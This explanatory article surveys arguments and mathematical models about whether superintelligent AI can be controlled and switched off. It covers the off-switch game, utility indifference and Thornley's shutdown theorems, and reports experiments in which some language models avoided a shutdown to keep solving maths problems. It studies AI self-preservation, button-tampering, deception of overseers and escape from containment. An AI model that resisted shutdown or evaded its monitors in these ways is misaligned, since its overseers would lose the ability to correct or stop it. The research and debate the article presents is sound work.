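When Vernor Vinge tried to write a story about a mind with amplified intelligence, the editor John Campbell replied: "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." An author who could work out everything such a character would think would already have such a mind. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, turned this difficulty into a proof by contradiction:

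1. Suppose that a person can accurately predict every decision of a superintelligence.
2. That person could then make the same decisions.
3. Anyone who can make the same decisions is as intelligent as the superintelligence.
4. By definition, a superintelligence is more intelligent than any person. So nobody can predict all its decisions.

The proof shows only that a person will fail to predict some of the system's decisions, and they might still predict most of them. It also ignores that someone with a copy of the system could predict its answer by running the copy, without becoming any cleverer. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, an article on a website about AI alignment, therefore limits the claim to prediction "without machine aid". For control, a forecast from a reliable machine is as good as one from unaided thought. But people would have to trust the machine, and a full copy of a dangerous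 system may itself be dangerous.

Unpredictable decisions can still have a predictable result. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in a 1997 match, chose moves that its programmers could not foresee, since otherwise they could have played as well as it did, but they knew it would try to win. Researchers call this combination *Vingean uncertainty*. When people believe a system is more capable, they are less sure of its next action but more sure of the outcome.

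The article *Vingean uncertainty* explains the difference with an imaginary chess player called RandomBlue, which picks its moves at random using the probabilities that an observer assigns to Deep Blue's possible moves. The observer has the same expectations about each player's next move, but expects to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. A move that looked poor to the observer is probably a blunder if RandomBlue plays it, but if Deep Blue plays it, the observer has probably missed something.

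Yampolskiy grants that people can do better than chance at predicting a superintelligence, and suggests as a rule of thumb that their surprise will grow in proportion to the gap in intelligence. He also quotes critics who think people can predict a good deal about a world with superintelligence. Nick Bostrom thought the values of those who build the first superintelligence would largely determine what the world looks like afterwards, so anyone who could guess those values could guess the outcome. The physicist Michael Nielsen pointed out that the laws of physics rule out some futures, however clever the system is.

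The chess example is reassuring partly because chess is simple. Deep Blue's programmers wrote its goal, whereas developers of current systems have to infer what goals training has produced. A game of chess also has no side effects. Yampolskiy argues that outside chess, infinitely many paths lead to any desirable state of the world, and most are unsafe. Someone may be confident that a system will find a cure for a disease but have no idea what it will do along the way. Predicting the outcome therefore helps with control only if people know the system's goal and the goal covers everything they care about.

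### Surprise from less able systems

Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* defines a system as *cognitively uncontainable* in a domain if people cannot imagine or search through all the options open to it there. This is usually because the system is smarter than they are, but it might also be less competent overall and search a region that people find hard to explore. For example, a program with no knowledge of radio could try millions of antenna shapes and find one that no engineer would have drawn. Arbital suggests that most anecdotes about surprising algorithms involve less competent systems of this kind, so such anecdotes are poor evidence that a system has surpassed its makers.

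A *strongly* uncontainable system uses facts that people do not know, so they could not recognise its plan as a good one even if they saw it in advance. For example, an eleventh-century householder could understand a plan to cool a room by running river water over its surfaces, but would not know enough physics to see from a drawing of an air conditioner why it would work.

Whether a system is uncontainable depends on the domain. Nobody can surprise a competent opponent at tic-tac-toe, because people can play it perfectly. People also know enough chemistry to be confident that no reagent will turn lead into gold. Human psychology is much less well understood, and people have often been surprised by how others manipulated them. *Strong uncontainability* therefore treats psychology as a domain where a powerful system could probably find methods that nobody would anticipate.

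The argument is strongest against containment that blocks a list of known escape routes, because an uncontainable system may find a route that is not on the list. Designers don't have to foresee every route if a gate admits only actions it can prove safe. But the gate is itself a physical device in a complicated world. An example on Arbital describes a tic-tac-toe program that turns its own transistors into a radio, gets onto the internet and pays a bystander to punch its opponent. The example is absurd, but it shows that a game is a closed domain only if the computer playing it is also closed off from the outside world.

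### How many responses a controller needs

Chin and colleagues include Ashby's law of requisite variety, which can be stated exactly, among their requirements for control. Suppose a disturbance moves a dial to one of eight positions, numbered 0 to 7. A regulator detects the position and can either leave the dial alone or turn it by four places.

| Disturbance moves the dial to | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
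|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final position if the regulator leaves it | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Final position if the regulator turns it by four | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The regulator does best by turning the dial whenever it lands on 4 or higher, which leaves four possible final positions. No strategy leaves fewer, because with eight disturbances and only two responses, the regulator has to use at least one response for four or more disturbances, and under any one response, different disturbances lead to different positions. In general, the number of outcomes is at least the number of disturbances divided by the number of responses. The disturbances carry three bits, the regulator can cancel one, and two remain. Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd later proved a related limit, that each bit of information a controller gathers about a system can reduce the system's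 disorder by at most one bit more than control without that information could.

Yampolskiy argues that a superintelligence can be safe only if it has a nearly unlimited range of responses, because it faces nearly unlimited possibilities in the real world. Limiting what such a creative system produces would take that range away. He takes this as evidence against control.

However, the law holds only if different disturbances always lead to different outcomes under the same response. A reset button that returns the dial to 0 from any position would let the regulator handle all eight disturbances with one response. A working off switch is similar, because it has the same result whatever the system was doing. Whether it keeps working depends on the system's incentives to leave it alone, which the law does not address. People may also accept several outcomes. If positions 0 to 3 are all acceptable,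 the regulator with two responses has full control.

Ashby's law concerns the variety of responses a controller has, not how intelligent it is, and people can add to their responses with tools, automatic safeguards and organisations. Ashby ended his 1956 book on cybernetics with a chapter on how to amplify regulation in this way. But Chin and colleagues point out that variety also depends on reaction time and reach. A supervisor with a hundred possible responses but time for only one has very little variety.

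Ashby also identified a weakness in regulators that act only on errors. A thermostat that measures only room temperature responds to an open window only after the room has cooled. It can never keep the temperature perfectly constant, because it needs changes in temperature to act on. People who correct an AI system only after it makes mistakes have the same limitation. They may keep the errors small, but that is little help if the first serious error is irreversible.

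A comment on the online essay *The control problem* applies similar reasoning to the AI system itself, arguing that even a well-meaning system would need feedback to keep its effects within bounds, but its finite hardware cannot measure and model all its interactions with a more complex world. This is a reason to expect side effects from any powerful system, but it does not show that they would be catastrophic, since engineers also manage with incomplete models by tracking the few quantities that matter most.

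#### The good regulator theorem

Roger Conant and Ashby proved in 1970 that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Yampolskiy adds the premise that people cannot model a superintelligence and concludes that they cannot regulate one.

Conant and Ashby used "model" in a much weaker sense than this argument requires. In their set-up, a regulator responds to the state of a system, and the state and the response together determine the outcome. A regulator is good if the outcomes vary as little as possible. They proved that any good regulator that is as simple as possible always gives the same response to the same state. The "model" is this mapping from states to responses. A thermostat that turns the heating on below 20 degrees and off above it has such a mapping, but it doesn't understand heat or the building. Many states can share one response, so a regulator can be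 far simpler than the system it regulates. The theorem also doesn't concern safety, because a regulator that reliably produced the same disaster would count as good.

Neither result therefore requires a controller as intelligent as the system, but both require the controller to tell apart states that need different responses and to act in time. Someone supervising a superintelligence would have to distinguish dangerous states from safe ones, and a system that wanted to avoid correction could make them look alike. This difficulty is serious, but it comes from deception, which neither theorem covers.

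### The order "Disobey!"

Yampolskiy also offers a proof that complete explicit control, the literal kind in his car example, is impossible. His example is a system given the order "Disobey!" If it obeys, it has to disobey, and if it disobeys, it has done what it was told. Whatever it does, it fails to follow the order.

The paradox of the order "Disobey!" is sound, but it has nothing to do with the capability gap. A dog, a soldier and a pocket calculator cannot follow the order either, and people control all three well enough. If control is the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, a system's inability to follow the order is not a failure of control, because the order sets no goal. A designer can have the system reply that it cannot interpret the order.

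Yampolskiy's argument about the opposite extreme, delegated control, has more substance. Yudkowsky once proposed that an AI should carry out what people would wish if they knew more, thought faster and had "grown up farther together". Yampolskiy argues that people today would reject the values of the humanity that emerged from this process, so a system that served those values would be in conflict with the people alive now. Between the two extremes, he sees only trade-offs of control against safety.

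He wrongly assumes that a superintelligent adviser must have better values than ours, and therefore different ones, to be of much use. A patient who wants to walk again can benefit enormously from a surgeon who wants the same thing, because the surgeon knows more. An adviser with superhuman knowledge and ordinary human aims would likewise be extremely useful, though nobody yet knows how to make sure that a system has those aims.

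Yampolskiy generalises the trade-off to capability and control, so that more of one means less of the other, and compares the pair to position and momentum in quantum physics. He cites Norbert Wiener, who wrote that people want a slave to be both intelligent and subservient, but that complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together. Yampolskiy also states that "restricted intelligence cannot outperform", but Deep Blue, which was restricted to chess, beat the best human player. A system's abilities outside its task may make it hard to control, and many useful tasks do not need those abilities.

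### *Control Inversion*

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist at the Future of Life Institute, which works on AI risks, argues in *Control Inversion* (2025) that increasingly autonomous AI will absorb power from people rather than give them power as a tool would. He says meaningful human control requires that people be able to understand the system, change its goals, set boundaries on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. He gives three arguments that nobody could meet these requirements for a superintelligence.

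Understanding may be less essential than the other four powers. Anaesthetists reliably put patients to sleep and wake them again, although scientists do not fully know how the drugs work. But anaesthetics do not adapt to the anaesthetist, and the less people understand a system that does adapt, the more they need those four powers to be dependable.

#### Control as a contest

Aguirre first argues that control is inherently adversarial because it puts people in conflict with a system faster and more strategic than they are, and that people will lose this conflict regardless of the constraints they impose at the start. *Precedents for the unprecedented* supports this with historical evidence that better organised newcomers have often rebuilt territories to suit themselves and left the previous inhabitants unable to undo the change.

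However, conquered peoples did not design their conquerors. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers a similar comparison in which chimpanzees, given the choice, should be careful about building humans. He thinks humans should be extremely cautious about creating agents more intelligent than themselves, but notes that they will control many aspects of how they build those agents and what power they give them.

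The argument also assumes that the system wants something that human control would prevent. In a model by Joshua Gans, an economist whom Yampolskiy quotes, greater power alone would not make a system an adversary. A control problem arises only if the system is more powerful than the person who switches it on, has different interests, and wants more resources than are already held by agents no stronger than that person.

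In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Gans applies the same logic to AI systems. Suppose an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips could switch on a stronger AI that accumulates power. The stronger AI would keep every resource it gained, so the paperclip AI would refuse to switch it on. If a weaker agent cannot control a stronger one, a clever enough AI should be as wary of powerful successors as people are. This result depends on the AI acting on its knowledge of the danger. Many people in the AI industry know of the danger, yet their companies continue to build stronger systems.

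*What would power-seeking misaligned AGI actually do* questions whether conflict with AI would end in human defeat. It uses evolutionary biology and game theory to argue that powerful agents with different goals often cooperate or avoid each other, and that an AI would probably do the same with people. This might save human lives, but it would not preserve human control. If people survived because a more powerful AI found it convenient, they could not reliably achieve their goals once it stopped being convenient.

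#### The slow chief executive

Aguirre's second argument applies even if the AI is perfectly aligned. It uses the example of a human chief executive who experiences time at one fiftieth of the company's speed. While the chief executive sleeps for eight hours, almost 17 days pass for everyone else, and a one-hour meeting lasts just over two days for them. As Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes it in *Import AI 435* (2025), the employees mean well but cannot wait, so they develop procedures for getting round the chief executive and make more and more decisions themselves. Clark found this "quite persuasive".

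The factor of 50 is an illustration. *The Problem* notes that transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire, but a model may need an enormous number of switches for one step of reasoning, so the ratio doesn't measure how fast it thinks. The article's other example, AlphaGo Zero, is more telling. This Go program started with no knowledge of the game and surpassed every human player in three days.

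Speed alone does not take control away from people. A computer performs billions of operations between two keystrokes and still waits for the next one. People can also set rules in advance that operate at the system's speed, as stock exchanges do by automatically halting trading after a steep fall in prices. The employees in Aguirre's example bypass their chief executive because waiting would hold up their work, and a customer who wants quick results would want them to. The argument is therefore mostly about what people must give up to keep control. They could make the system wait for them before any decision they cannot reverse, but it would then achieve less.

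People also direct experts who know far more than they do. Patients decide whether to have an operation, and elected ministers with no scientific training run health departments. They don't need to follow the expert's reasoning, because they can ask for a second opinion, check results and dismiss or sue someone who betrays their trust. Yampolskiy instead draws a comparison with babies, who are looked after by much more intelligent adults but are not in charge of them. Patients and ministers have more control than babies because they set the goals and can change advisers.

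It is uncertain how far these methods would extend to superintelligence. A second opinion from another AI system is of little use if the two systems share the same flaw or cooperate with each other, and the threat of a lawsuit would not deter a program. Checking results is more promising where it is easy, as with a mathematical proof, but it is much harder for advice on economic policy whose effects take a decade to appear.

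### What designers can decide in advance

The most common reply to arguments from the gap is that the system need never work against its controllers, because, as Everitt and Hutter argue, its designers decide its goals. Their 2018 paper, *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, examines how this can go wrong in systems that learn from rewards. For example, designers may specify the wrong reward, or the system may learn to tamper with the reward signal. The paper describes a way to remove the source of each type of problem. Stuart Russell likewise argues that people would have roughly no chance of controlling a superintelligence that arrived from outer space as a sealed box, but that this is fortunately not the task.

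Yampolskiy answers that in practice it may well be. He estimates that a leading AI conference attracts over 10,000 people and its safety workshop about 100. Even if each safety researcher is ten times as productive as the other attendees, he puts the chance that the first general AI comes from someone who designed it for safety at 9 per cent at most. But this assumes that each group's chance of inventing general AI is proportional to its conference attendance, adjusted for productivity. A handful of companies build the most capable systems, and several of them employ alignment teams. The outcome depends on whether those teams' methods work and whether anyone listens to them, which attendance figures don't measure.

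*Emergence and control* raises a better objection. It is easy to make a whirlpool by putting a rock in a river, but steering the whirlpool is far harder because its behaviour depends on the rock's shape, the water's speed and depth, and much else. Similarly, developers may know how to produce an intelligent system long before they know how to give it a particular goal. Everitt and Hutter describe an opportunity that designers can only partly use with current training methods.

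Nobody has yet shown how to use that opportunity for a superintelligence. Yampolskiy treats this as evidence that the problem may be unsolvable, and puts the burden of proof on anyone who says it can be solved. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher whom Yampolskiy quotes, thinks early failures are only weak evidence that no solution exists, because researchers usually take about ten years to either solve a cleanly stated algorithmic problem or prove it impossible. He adds that if the clean versions of alignment turned out to be impossible, the remaining problem would be messier and take more work, but it might consist of a long list of relatively easy tasks.

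Ten years is too optimistic, at least for mathematics. The Riemann hypothesis had been open for 167 years when Alpöge and Claude proved it in November 2026. That history still supports Christiano's main inference, because more than a century of failure did not mean that no proof existed. The comparison is limited, though, because mathematicians could fail as often as they liked, and a program could check the successful attempt. With a superintelligence, people might not recognise a failed attempt in time to make another.

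The burden of proof depends on what people are deciding. As Yudkowsky pointed out, a claim that control is impossible has to cover every possible design, and Yampolskiy has given no argument that does. But someone who wants to build a system that could end human self-government has to show that this system is safe, and the lack of a proof that control is impossible does not show that.

### Limiting power instead of intelligence

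Aguirre's third argument concerns the people and companies that build AI. Competition encourages them to cut corners, customers save money by delegating more, and systems might spread by themselves. Each of these undermines controls that could work in principle. He accepts that controlled superintelligence may be technically possible if people formally verify systems and expand their abilities gradually and with extreme care, but he thinks this would require a near-complete reversal of current priorities. His case is therefore strongest as a forecast about the present course, and it does not prove that control is impossible.

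Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, gave the most developed reply in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argued that what matters is power, the ability to change one's surroundings, and that intelligence does not automatically bring it. People owe most of their power to technology. Institutions can use a very capable system while limiting its permissions, auditing and monitoring it, and installing fail-safes. Similarly, even a brilliant accountant may need a second signature to move a company's money. Narayanan and Kapoor also expected businesses to have commercial reasons to keep control, since an unreliable system is hard to sell.

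In November 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan revised the position with Rishi Bommasani in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They call AI transformative, expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research, without assuming that this leads to superintelligence. They still argue that how fast AI affects the world will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on what AI can do. They also see a "growing chasm" between how AI performs on tasks whose results can be verified and on open-ended ones.

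The gap in capability between people and an AI system may vary by domain. A system could far exceed people at mathematics and programming while people kept an advantage in the looser judgments that running an institution requires. If that advantage disappeared, people would face a superior system in the domains where they find it hardest to check results.

Limits on a system's power can fail however intelligent the system is. If an action requires a second person's signature, a persuasive system may talk that person into signing, and a company in a hurry may drop the requirement. Narayanan and Kapoor's reply therefore rebuts the claim that greater intelligence guarantees victory, but it answers Aguirre's third argument only with a competing forecast about whether institutions will keep such limits in place. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan themselves urge institutional reform and regard society's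 resilience as the most neglected defence.

### Whether to build such systems

Yampolskiy wants every option considered, including moratoriums and partial bans on some types of AI, and he does not want safety researchers to give up. He suggests combining many powerful but narrow systems instead of building one all-powerful system. Eric Drexler set out this approach, called comprehensive AI services, in a report for the Future of Humanity Institute. The report argues that the ability to learn is separable from competence at a task. Yampolskiy hopes that giving up some general capability in this way would keep people in partial control.

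*Control Inversion* makes no policy proposals, but its argument is meant to discourage even a selfish developer. The first company or country to build superintelligence would not possess it for long, so winning the race would gain it nothing. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, does make proposals, and calls for closing "the gates to AGI and superintelligence" and building other things instead. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most kinds of task.)

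People can also accept that no guarantee is possible and still want to build general AI. *Position Paper* (2025), which proposes "bounded alignment", argues that the goal of perfectly safe AGI misunderstands general intelligence, because both the agent and its surroundings are complex and changing. It argues that an AI agent should instead acquire a personal code of ethics that it applies to all its goals and actions. Everitt and Hutter would responsibly pursue superhuman systems with aligned goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would continue to develop and use AI while strengthening the institutions around it. Christiano thought even a proof that alignment is impossible would be useful, because nobody wants an unaligned system and the proof would help people agree not to build one.

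In 2022 the philosopher Sven Nyholm questioned the assumption, shared by almost everyone in this debate, that control over AI would be good. As Chin and colleagues summarise his argument, control can be direct or indirect and robust or fragile, and its value depends on who controls whom. Self-control is usually good, but control over others can amount to slavery, so some forms of control over AI systems may be bad. Wiener's remark about the intelligent slave makes this worry hard to dismiss as far-fetched. But the comparison with slavery fully applies only if AI systems have interests that control could harm.

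In a 2023 reply, Vacek defended the idea of limited but considerable control over AI. Chin and colleagues avoid part of the dispute by defining control so that people can have it without commanding AI systems.

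## Mathematical models of when a system accepts being switched off

A working off switch would let people stop a system that they can neither predict nor outthink. But a system that can interfere with the switch may have a reason to do so. Researchers have built mathematical models to find out when a system would have such a reason and how designers could remove it.

### Why most goals give a reason to keep running

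A robot told to fetch coffee has a reason to avoid shutdown even if it doesn't fear death because, as Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Steve Omohundro in 2008 and Nick Bostrom in 2012 argued more generally that staying in operation helps an agent achieve almost any goal, so agents with very different goals may all try to avoid shutdown. Bostrom called such widely useful means *instrumentally convergent*.

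An agent can have a reason to avoid shutdown without acting on it. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, points out that an agent may have many goals, and that respect for people's wishes could be one that outweighs the rest. A catastrophe would also prevent the agent from achieving many of the goals it might have. We need further assumptions about what else the agent values, and how much, to get from "shutdown would hinder this goal" to "the agent will resist even when its actions threaten humanity".

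In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023), Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar argue that resistance to shutdown is likely, not just possible, when an agent faces a situation unlike anything in its training. They start with any goal for which shutting down is the best choice, and swap the value of being off with the value of some state that the agent can keep returning to. Under the new goal, a sufficiently patient agent does better by staying on, because it can collect the reward repeatedly. Each goal that favours shutdown therefore has at least one counterpart that favours staying on, and many if there are many such states. If training leaves all these goals equally likely, the agent will probably avoid shutdown.

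Thorstad disputes the assumption of equal likelihood. Someone who has learned not to steal won't take an unattended albino snake, even if they have never seen one and could misuse it in many ways. Trained systems also apply what they have learned to new cases, though imperfectly. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) makes a similar objection to related theorems by Alexander Turner and colleagues, arguing that what an agent would do under most rearrangements of its values reveals little about what it will actually do. The objection is strong, but it leaves open what systems learn about shutdown from current training.

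### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, model a robot that wants to do what is best for a human but is unsure what that is. The robot has an action in mind whose value to the human is U, which may be negative. It has three choices:

- It can act at once, bypassing the human, which is worth U.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can defer, by proposing the action and waiting while the human either allows it or switches the robot off.

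In an *assistance game*, a machine tries to satisfy preferences that only the human knows. Here, a robot can act, switch itself off, or defer to a human, who either allows the action or switches the robot off. A rational human allows the action exactly when U, its value to the human, is positive. Deferring therefore keeps the good outcomes and replaces the bad ones with 0, so on average it is never worse than acting or switching itself off. If the robot thinks that U might be positive or negative, deferring is strictly better.

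The robot defers because the human's decision carries information. A lightning strike that cut its power would carry none, so the robot would have a reason to protect itself against lightning. It would have a similar reason to resist being switched off by a human who pressed the switch at random. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say, for example, that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler a big red off switch.

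#### How much human error the robot tolerates

A simple example shows how the robot's confidence and the human's mistakes interact. Suppose an action is worth +10 with probability p and −10 otherwise, and the human misjudges it with probability e, whether the action is good or bad.

Acting at once is worth 10p − 10(1 − p), or 10(2p − 1), on average. If the robot defers, a good action goes ahead with probability p(1 − e) and a bad one with probability (1 − p)e. Deferring is therefore worth 10p(1 − e) − 10(1 − p)e, or 10(p − e), on average. When p is at least one half, the robot gains by deferring only if e is below 1 − p.

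| Robot's probability that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring to a human who errs 10% of the time | Human error rate below which deferring is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 2 | 5 | 40% |
| 0.80 | 6 | 7 | 20% |
| 0.95 | 9 | 8.5 | 5% |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 8.9 | 1% |

The human is equally reliable in every row. The robot stops deferring because it has become more confident, as one would expect of a system that knows more than its overseer. The overseer may also make mistakes more often as the system's proposals get harder to judge. Deference based on uncertainty therefore weakens as the capability gap grows, which is when people would most want to rely on it.

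The human gains on average when the robot stops deferring, but only if the robot is right about its own reliability. At p = 0.95, the human then gets 9 instead of 8.5. Either way, the human can no longer stop the robot.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a more general formula for a robot whose belief about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of deferring over the next best choice is σ² × s − |μ| × c, where s measures how strongly the human's willingness to allow the action rises with its value, and c is the probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess. This advantage grows with the robot's uncertainty and the quality of the human's judgement, and shrinks when the robot strongly expects the action to be good or bad.

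Designers could make the robot defer more by making it more uncertain than its evidence warrants, but it would also be less useful. In simulations, this loss of usefulness grew with the number of actions the robot could choose from. The model also assumes that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about U. If there are other sources, the robot may prefer to put the switch out of reach, learn from them and decide for itself.

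Later versions of the game make the incentives less predictable. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), the human and the AI each know things that the other does not, and giving either of them more information can make the AI defer more or less often. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) extends the game to several agents. Designers can make the agents defer in particular cases by choosing what the agents believe about the game and about the human's rationality.

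### When the system is wrong about what people want

The robot in the off-switch game may be unsure about the human's preferences, but the range of preferences it considers includes the true ones. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows what can happen without that assumption. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the original name for assistance games.)

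In his example, a safe action is worth 1. A risky action is worth 2 in half of all cases and −50 in the other half, and only the human knows which case applies. One robot in ten has a sign error in its model of the human's preferences, so that it expects +54 where the human would suffer −50. Such a robot prefers the risky action in both cases, whatever the human recommends. A faulty robot and a bad case occur together 5 per cent of the time, which produces an average loss of 2.5. Since the human can never gain more than 2, the human loses on average whatever they do.

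Adding a shutdown instruction does not help, because the faulty robot has no reason to follow it. The robot is still unsure which of two cases it is in, but the instruction cannot reveal whether it is right about either. Carey then supposes that engineers hard-code the robot to obey. The human can now recommend the safe action and shut down any robot that ignores the advice, a strategy worth 0.9 on average. But if robots can avoid situations in which the button works, faulty ones will, and the game becomes a losing one again.

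Carey's objection is serious because an off switch is needed mainly when something else has gone wrong. To rule out every such error, designers would have to make the system uncertain about everything that could matter, and exact reasoning over so many possibilities is computationally infeasible. He would prefer shutdown to depend on one small module that engineers can verify. Such a module would be much easier to prove correct than a model of human preferences, although the proof would also have to cover the ways the system could avoid the module.

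#### Why adjusting the rewards is difficult

In 2015 Nate Soares and colleagues proposed that a corrigible system should accept correction and shutdown, tend to repair safety measures that break, and preserve people's ability to correct it as it changes or builds other systems.

One way to make a system accept shutdown is to reward it for shutting down. In Carey's example, a large enough reward makes the faulty robots shut down when told to, but it also makes the working robots shut down, so nobody gets anything useful.

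A subtler method is *utility indifference*, which Stuart Armstrong proposed. The system receives exactly as much utility for shutting down as it would have expected from carrying on, so it should have no preference between the two. Soares and colleagues found that such an agent can still fail to be reliably correctable, and Carey shows that small incentives can change its behavior. If avoiding the button would slightly reduce the robot's utility, it leaves the button alone, but if it can put the button's parts to slightly better use, it avoids shutdown. Indifference also gives it no reason to build an off switch into its successors. Designers could tell the robot to defer whenever it is indifferent, but an agent that is always indifferent would then always defer, leaving little point in giving it autonomy.

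### Thornley's theorems

Thornley (2024) explains in *The shutdown problem* why this balance is so hard to strike, even for agents that do not maximise a utility function. He considers an agent that can leave its shutdown button alone, try to prevent people from pressing it, or try to get it pressed. If the agent meets some ordinary conditions of consistent choice and does not care about button-tampering in itself, it will try to prevent shutdown whenever it prefers the outcome in which it keeps running, and try to cause shutdown whenever it prefers the outcome in which it shuts down.

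Useful agents will usually prefer either earlier or later shutdown. Thornley imagines an agent that can live a short or a long life and discover 0 to 5 facts in either. To be useful, it must prefer more facts to fewer in lives of the same length. If it is indifferent between a short life with 3 facts and a long life with 2, it must therefore prefer a long life with 3 facts to the short life with 3. By the same reasoning, it can be indifferent between any given short life and at most one long life. So of the 36 ways to pair a short life with a long one, it can be indifferent in at most 6, and in at least 30 it will prefer one shutdown time to the other.

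The time and energy needed to tamper with a shutdown button will not always deter a useful agent. An agent patient enough to be useful will accept some loss now for a larger gain later, and Thornley proves that it will sometimes accept a loss now to influence a later shutdown. More patient agents will accept larger losses.

Thorstad replies that the theorems leave out the request to shut down. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. Similarly, an agent that would rather keep running may change its mind when a person urgently asks it to stop, because the request is evidence that continuing would be disastrous and because the agent may care about doing what people ask. Thornley argues that it would be hard to train a strong and general enough aversion to tampering with shutdown. Thorstad thinks an agent that sometimes disobeys is very different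 from one that ignores a warning of catastrophe.

Thorstad is right that the theorems do not show that catastrophe is likely. However, his reply works only if the agent treats a request as good evidence or cares about the person who makes it, and Carey's faulty robot does neither. The theorems matter most for agents whose training has gone wrong in that way.

### Agents that do not care how long they run

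The indifference problem arises only if the agent can rank every pair of outcomes. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents that cannot rank some pairs. A person might prefer mint ice cream with chocolate chips to plain mint, yet have no preference between pistachio and either one. Similarly, these agents would have preferences between lives of the same length but none between lives of different lengths, however much one of them improved. Thornley calls this condition "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories" (POST).

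His example is an agent that cares only about paperclips and can allow or resist shutdown. Resisting costs it one paperclip.

| Choice | Paperclips if shutdown comes early | Paperclips if shutdown comes late | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 (90% likely) | 3 (10% likely) | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 (10% likely) | 2 (90% likely) | 1.8 |

An ordinary paperclip maximiser resists, because 1.8 is more than 1.2. A POST-agent compares the choices separately for each possible lifespan. Allowing shutdown gives it one more paperclip in either case, so it allows shutdown. Thornley calls this *neutrality*, meaning that the agent never gives up anything it values to change how long it is likely to run. The argument works even if the agent's goals are thoroughly misaligned, which makes the proposal attractive as a backup for when alignment fails.

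The proof assumes that the agent always loses something it cares about by resisting shutdown. That is usually plausible, since resistance takes time and resources, but the proof does not apply when the agent loses nothing by resisting or when resisting happens to help with the task.

The agent's reasoning also looks like a familiar mistake. In Thorstad's example, someone argues that they shouldn't pay their taxes because they would be richer if they hadn't paid, whether or not they go to jail. They have overlooked that paying keeps them out of jail. Thornley discusses a similar case, in which a car owner can pay a shady character $10 to keep the windshield from being smashed. Thornley answers that the owner would rather pay and have an intact windshield than save the money and have a smashed one, whereas a POST-agent has no preference between a long life and a short one, so it overlooks nothing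 relevant to its preferences. Thorstad objects that people may want the agent to have such a preference. A neutral agent would be as likely to choose a short run as a long one, no matter how many more coins it could collect for its user in the long run.

Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, train agents towards neutrality by reducing their reward when they keep choosing runs of the same length. Thorstad reports that in small grid worlds the agents became almost fully neutral and collected nearly as many coins as possible for each length of run. This is only weak evidence that the method would work for capable agents, because grid worlds are far simpler than the settings in which resistance to shutdown would be dangerous.

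### Other recent proposals

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) starts from the version of the off-switch game with private information and adds a penalty when the assistant loses a working off switch. The switch counts as working if the assistant ends up off after waiting for the human and receiving an "off" reply. The assistant therefore has a reason to preserve the switch even when it is confident about the task. This approach requires designers to specify correctly which states count as off and to make sure that training produces an agent whose values include the penalty.

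*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) combines the two main ideas, uncertainty about human preferences and preferences that leave some options unranked. In its game, the human's message includes a shutdown instruction, and the robot can follow it, block it or shut itself down. The proposal also depends on designers successfully giving the robot the objective of satisfying human preferences.

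Another idea is to make the system care about its supervisor. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has compared the relationship he hopes for between AI and people to that between a mother and her child. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) tests a toy model in which a mother supervises a learning child, and her requests interrupt the child's rewards. When the child can switch her off, it does so unless its reward for care is at least about 82 per cent of the reward it earns for itself. In simulations where the child's own reward was high, it often switched off a mother who issued stop requests, but almost never one who issued corrections. To protect her, the reward for care would have to grow with the child's other rewards, which it did not do in this model.

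### What language models do

These models describe agents with stable preferences. Language models may not have any, so researchers have also tested directly whether they accept shutdown.

In the most discussed experiment, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Thorstad reports that the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, avoided shutdown and went on to later problems between 88 and 95 per cent of the time. Instructing the models to allow shutdown reduced the rate to 2 per cent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over every other instruction lowered its rate to 2 per cent.

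Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* argues that the models were mostly confused about which instruction took priority. The researchers built a similar test with a stricter measure, counting anything except immediate compliance as a failure. Gemini 2.5 Pro complied 7 per cent of the time at first, and 84 per cent when the instructions warned it that a shutdown might come and told it to comply. When the researchers also told it that shutdown mattered more than the maths and explained how to comply, it did so in all 1,000 trials. It still complied every time when they said that a newer model would replace it. The same instructions worked for o3 and o4-mini, and all three models complied fully if the shutdown came after they had finished the task.

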